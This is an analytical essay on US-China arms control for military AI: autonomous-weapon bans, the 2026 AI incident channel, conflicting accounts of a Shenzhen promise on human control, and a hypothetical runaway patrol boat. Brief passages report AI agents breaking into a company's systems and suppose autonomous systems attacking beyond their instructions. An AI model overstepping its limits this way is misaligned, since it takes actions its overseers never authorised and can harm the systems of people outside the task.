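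The delegates disagreed that the definition was narrow. They argued that weapons without human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries like the United States. But China's definition requires more than a lack of oversight, so an unsupervised weapon that attacks only warships would still pass the fourth test and fall outside the ban.

Bans often start narrow, and China has accepted one that affected its own industry. In 1995, the Chinese arms company Norinco was offering foreign buyers a portable laser that could damage eyesight. States agreed on the blinding-laser protocol that year, and China joined it in 1998. In 2022, China invited other countries to propose more precise criteria for autonomy and evolution, so its five tests may be an opening position.

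Other governments have also proposed fairly narrow bans. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, suggested outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The loitering drone would also remain lawful under that proposal, but with stricter rules on human control than China suggests. The ICRC would go further and ban any autonomous weapon that directly targets people, even if an officer could recall it.

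Compared with the American position, China's offer has some value because it accepts that at least one kind of autonomous weapon should be illegal, which gives diplomats a text to improve. But until China drops some of the five conditions, its support for a ban is poor evidence that it would limit its own forces. China would be making a real concession if it agreed to ban every lethal autonomous weapon that nobody can stop, whether or not the weapon also learns and kills indiscriminately.

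States that want stricter rules could write a treaty outside the CCW without the consent of China, Russia or the United States, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But none of the three has joined either of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

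## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and could it prevent a crisis?

In November 2024, Washington and Beijing both published a sentence saying that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the only specific commitment on military AI that they have published in matching words. In September 2026 they added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that on 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but no published text contains that promise. None of this limits what either country may build. The channel could help keep an accident from growing into a crisis, but it would seldom be fast enough to stop the accident.

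### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their countries' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They issued no joint statement. The United States said the two sides had "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety and that it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China called the talks constructive and complained about American restrictions on its technology.

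Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also wanted countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the sentence on nuclear weapons, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch them by itself. The sentence also doesn't cover the warning systems a leader would rely on when deciding to launch. Its main value is that both governments published the same words, which they have rarely done since.

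### One dialogue, two names

The Trump administration reopened the subject in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

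Trade officials have since taken over most of the work. Fudan University contrasts this with the Geneva talks, which followed the usual pattern of diplomacy and scientific exchange. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

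Trade teams meet often, so they can keep a conversation going, but they don't command ships or drones. The AI talks may also now suffer if the trade talks fail. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the governments extended the trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The two countries would also establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

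China's State Council published nearly the same sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The Chinese version uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI" ("super intelligence"), and it puts the next exchange "in November". Asked about the new term, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference in terms may never matter, because the White House uses "SI" for AI in general. But if one side later argued that "super intelligence" means only the most powerful models, a patrol boat's steering software would fall outside the agreement.

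The channel may not cover military accidents. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed risks such as runaway AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments separately promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. An accident with a naval drone could fall under either arrangement, and each office might assume the other was handling it.

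The presidents sounded far apart in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and reports his claim that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control.

### Three versions of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he gave a third version, saying both sides agreed that "no major military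 operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. The first covers every military decision AI makes, however small. The second covers only "major" actions but seems to apply throughout them. One person could satisfy the third by approving the start of an operation and leaving the rest to machines.

The Chinese account has none of the three. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version, because it isn't limited to military AI. It is also weaker, because Xi did not claim that the two countries had agreed to do this. The account never mentions weapons or military operations.

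Outsiders can't tell whether Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a firmer promise or the presidents said more in private than China chose to publish. The understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese officer who reads the official account learns nothing about a rule for military operations, so he could follow Bessent's version only if Xi had also sent orders through the PLA.

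Trump gave another account on 20 November, saying that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This was a big change from September, when he wanted to leave the subject alone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work or be monitored.

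It is not publicly known whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The trade talks are better documented. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 25 November that a new working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on the two previous days. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

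### "Major", "involved" and "incident"

To follow the rule as Bessent described it, both militaries would first have to decide what it forbids. Taken literally, the rule about "any military decisions" would ban the automatic defences that warships use against incoming missiles, which the presidents almost certainly did not intend.

The word "major" solves this problem but leaves unclear which actions count. Bombing an airfield presumably does. But sinking one uncrewed boat, jamming a satellite for ten minutes or shutting down a port's computers might also start a crisis, and an officer could honestly think each was too small to count.

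"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that he switches on a swarm in the morning and reads its report in the evening. The PLA's slogan that humans plan and AI executes would fit the rule under the looser meaning. The American targeting campaign in Iran, where officers were supposed to review every target that software proposed, would also fit under that meaning.

People were also involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, so the Shenzhen rule would not have prevented the closest the two countries are known to have come to an AI-related clash. A better rule for that case would require somebody to check the evidence independently before acting on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a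 machine's recommendations.

The incident channel has similar gaps. It isn't clear which incidents are serious enough to justify using it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, as *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting.

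Several specialists have tried to fill these gaps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report such cases, and technical staff would have to judge which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

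These suggestions would suit civilian AI. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a company can report an incident like that without revealing military secrets, but a navy that reports a fault in an armed boat reveals a weakness to its rival.

### Twenty minutes with a runaway boat

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese uncrewed patrol boat is ten nautical miles from an American destroyer in the South China Sea. Its software crashes and restarts, loses contact with the operator and misidentifies the destroyer as a ship to inspect. The boat heads for the destroyer at 30 knots and will arrive in 20 minutes. It carries only cameras, but the American crew can't know this.

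If the channel worked unusually well, a duty officer in Beijing would have permission to send an alert at once, and each office that received it would pass it on in two minutes.

| Minute | Distance (nautical miles) | At sea | On shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | The boat turns towards the destroyer | The operator sees the link drop, as it often does |
| 4 | 8 | The destroyer calls by radio, and nobody is aboard the boat to answer | The operator tries to reconnect |
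| 8 | 6 | The destroyer changes course, and the boat follows | The operator reports that he has lost control |
| 10 | 5 | The crew prepares to fire | Beijing sends an alert to Washington |
| 16 | 2 | The captain, fearing explosives, sinks the boat | The alert reaches the regional command in Hawaii |
| 20 | 0 | A Chinese frigate that saw the shots asks for orders | The alert reaches the destroyer |

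The alert goes from Beijing to an office in Washington, then to the Pentagon, Hawaii, the fleet's headquarters and the ship. Each of these five steps takes two minutes, so the alert takes ten minutes to reach the ship and arrives four minutes after the captain has fired.

A direct radio call would work better. If the Chinese operator's commander could speak to the destroyer at minute 8, the captain would hear within a minute that the boat was out of control and unarmed, while it was still more than five miles away. The two navies could build on the code for unplanned encounters that they and other Pacific navies adopted in 2014, which includes standard signals and radio phrases. But the code is voluntary, and the boat has no crew to answer a radio call, so a shore station would have to answer for it.

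The American captain might also suspect a trick, since an attacker could claim a malfunction to make him hold his fire. The Chinese commander could make the message more believable by giving the destroyer permission to sink the boat. An attacker would gain little from a message that let the destroyer fire, and a navy whose boat had really malfunctioned would lose only that boat.

The channel between capitals becomes useful at minute 20. Beijing has already told Washington that its boat malfunctioned, so it can't easily claim later that the Americans fired without cause. It also has good reason to tell the frigate to hold fire. Washington knows it doesn't have to prepare for a second attack. The boat is lost, but nobody has died, and the two governments can argue about compensation.

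If Beijing takes two days to approve the first message, most of this benefit disappears. By then the frigate's captain will have had to decide what to do, and people in both countries will have seen a video of the sinking. If the incident involved a missile instead of the boat, there might not be time even for the radio call.

### Who answers the telephone?

Washington and Beijing agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. The problem has usually been getting Chinese officials to respond, not the equipment. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority, and during the balloon incident of 2023 Chinese officials did not take American calls.

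Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to how Beijing makes decisions. Nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, she says in the Straits Times, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own, and Xi's purges may have made them even slower to admit an accident to a foreign power.

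China has also cut off military talks to show displeasure. It cancelled several kinds of meeting in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. Chinese officers have long complained that safety rules mainly make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. In their view, some uncertainty helps keep the Americans away.

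Communication between the two militaries has not always failed. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that none was coming. Li took the call, but it was meant to reassure China and did not require him to admit a mistake or make a quick decision.

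The United States and the Soviet Union did more with their hotline, which they set up in 1963 after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate them properly. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way only to help the ship. His message explained a sudden military movement before the other side could misread it, which is close to what an AI incident channel would need to do.

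A government can also receive a message without passing it to the people who need it. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but Moscow never passed the notice to its radar crews. They saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. A channel that ends at a trade ministry could fail in the same way.

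### The case for modest steps

Erica Lonergan, an American political scientist writing in War on the Rocks (2026), argues for judging the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make their forces more transparent. They don't cap weapons, and nobody enforces them. Countries can adopt them while competing hard because neither side wants an accidental war.

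Her Cold War examples include the 1963 hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents, which suggests that existing channels can be adapted to new technologies. She also thinks such measures can give early warning. If a state that has always announced its exercises suddenly stops, its rival has a reason to look more closely.

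Lonergan acknowledges two weaknesses in such arrangements. States can stop complying, as Russia did in 2023, after it had invaded Ukraine, when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document. Governments can also become so absorbed in negotiating that the talks replace practical results. The second danger seems real here, since Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and still have not said publicly who will answer the incident channel.

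Her general case is convincing, but the Soviet example may be too optimistic a guide to China. Soviet leaders were willing to use the hotline and sent its first crisis message in June 1967. Chinese leaders have often preferred to stay silent until they have a position. A confidence-building measure with China would therefore work best if officers could follow it without asking Beijing.

In September 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She points out that an autonomous system might attack because it malfunctioned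 or exceeded its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell that the attack wasn't ordered.

Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and he wants further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that either government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is sensible because in the first minutes an honest official may not know what happened.

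His third idea is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. This would fix the biggest fault in the Shenzhen understanding, but it will be slow. According to Brookings, the experts in its dialogue with Tsinghua needed two parallel glossaries of AI terms, one American and one Chinese, to understand each other.

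The proposed limits on cyberattacks would be hard to apply because the access spies gain to read files in a foreign network can later be used for sabotage. If an AI agent entered a power company's network and only copied files, Washington might call it espionage, which neither country has promised to give up, while Beijing might call it the start of an attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

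Unlike these ideas, an older one might get a message to the destroyer in time. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The original set rules for how captains should behave near each other's ships and required the two navies to meet regularly to go through complaints. A new version could set how far an uncrewed boat must stay from a foreign warship, what it must do when it loses its link, and which radio frequency its shore station must answer. Captains could then apply the rules within minutes, without a call between presidents.

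### Checking a promise about software

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos. But one line in a settings file may determine whether a drone needs permission to fire. An engineer could change that line before an inspection and change it back afterwards without changing how the drone looks.

Showing the inspectors the software would not solve this. They could not be sure that the copy they saw was the one in the drone, or that the next update would not change it. Neural networks are also opaque. An army has good reason to refuse inspection, because inspectors who studied a network closely might learn how to fool it. Lonergan doubts that the two countries could agree on arms control for AI, partly because it would be hard to detect cheating and to persuade states to disclose what they have.

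But states can still check some things. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states could mark autonomous vehicles, and any passing ship could see whether a boat carried the agreed light or flag. Radar would show whether it kept its distance. Two navies could invite each other's observers to watch a boat lose its link and stop. A demonstration can't prove that the boat will always stop, but if the same model later kept sailing without its link, the observers' navy would know that something had changed.

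Investigators could also check that a boat's data log had not been altered, even if they received it months later. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Suppose the runaway boat had been copying its log to shore until the link failed. Beijing could send Washington the hash of that copy within minutes and keep the log itself secret. If it released the log three months later, American engineers could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the file since Beijing sent the hash. They could not be sure whether anyone had falsified the log before then, and it would not cover the boat's last minutes, after the link failed.

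The easiest thing to verify is whether somebody answers the channel. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour. A test once a month would be much less convincing. If Chinese or American officials failed to answer 22 per cent of calls at random, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering all twelve tests in a year:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

If officials answered a test call every day for a year, that would be strong evidence that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of calls. Test messages contain no secrets, so neither army would have much reason to refuse them. Answered tests would show that the equipment worked and somebody was at the desk, but a duty officer who answers every test may still need permission from superiors to say anything during a real accident.
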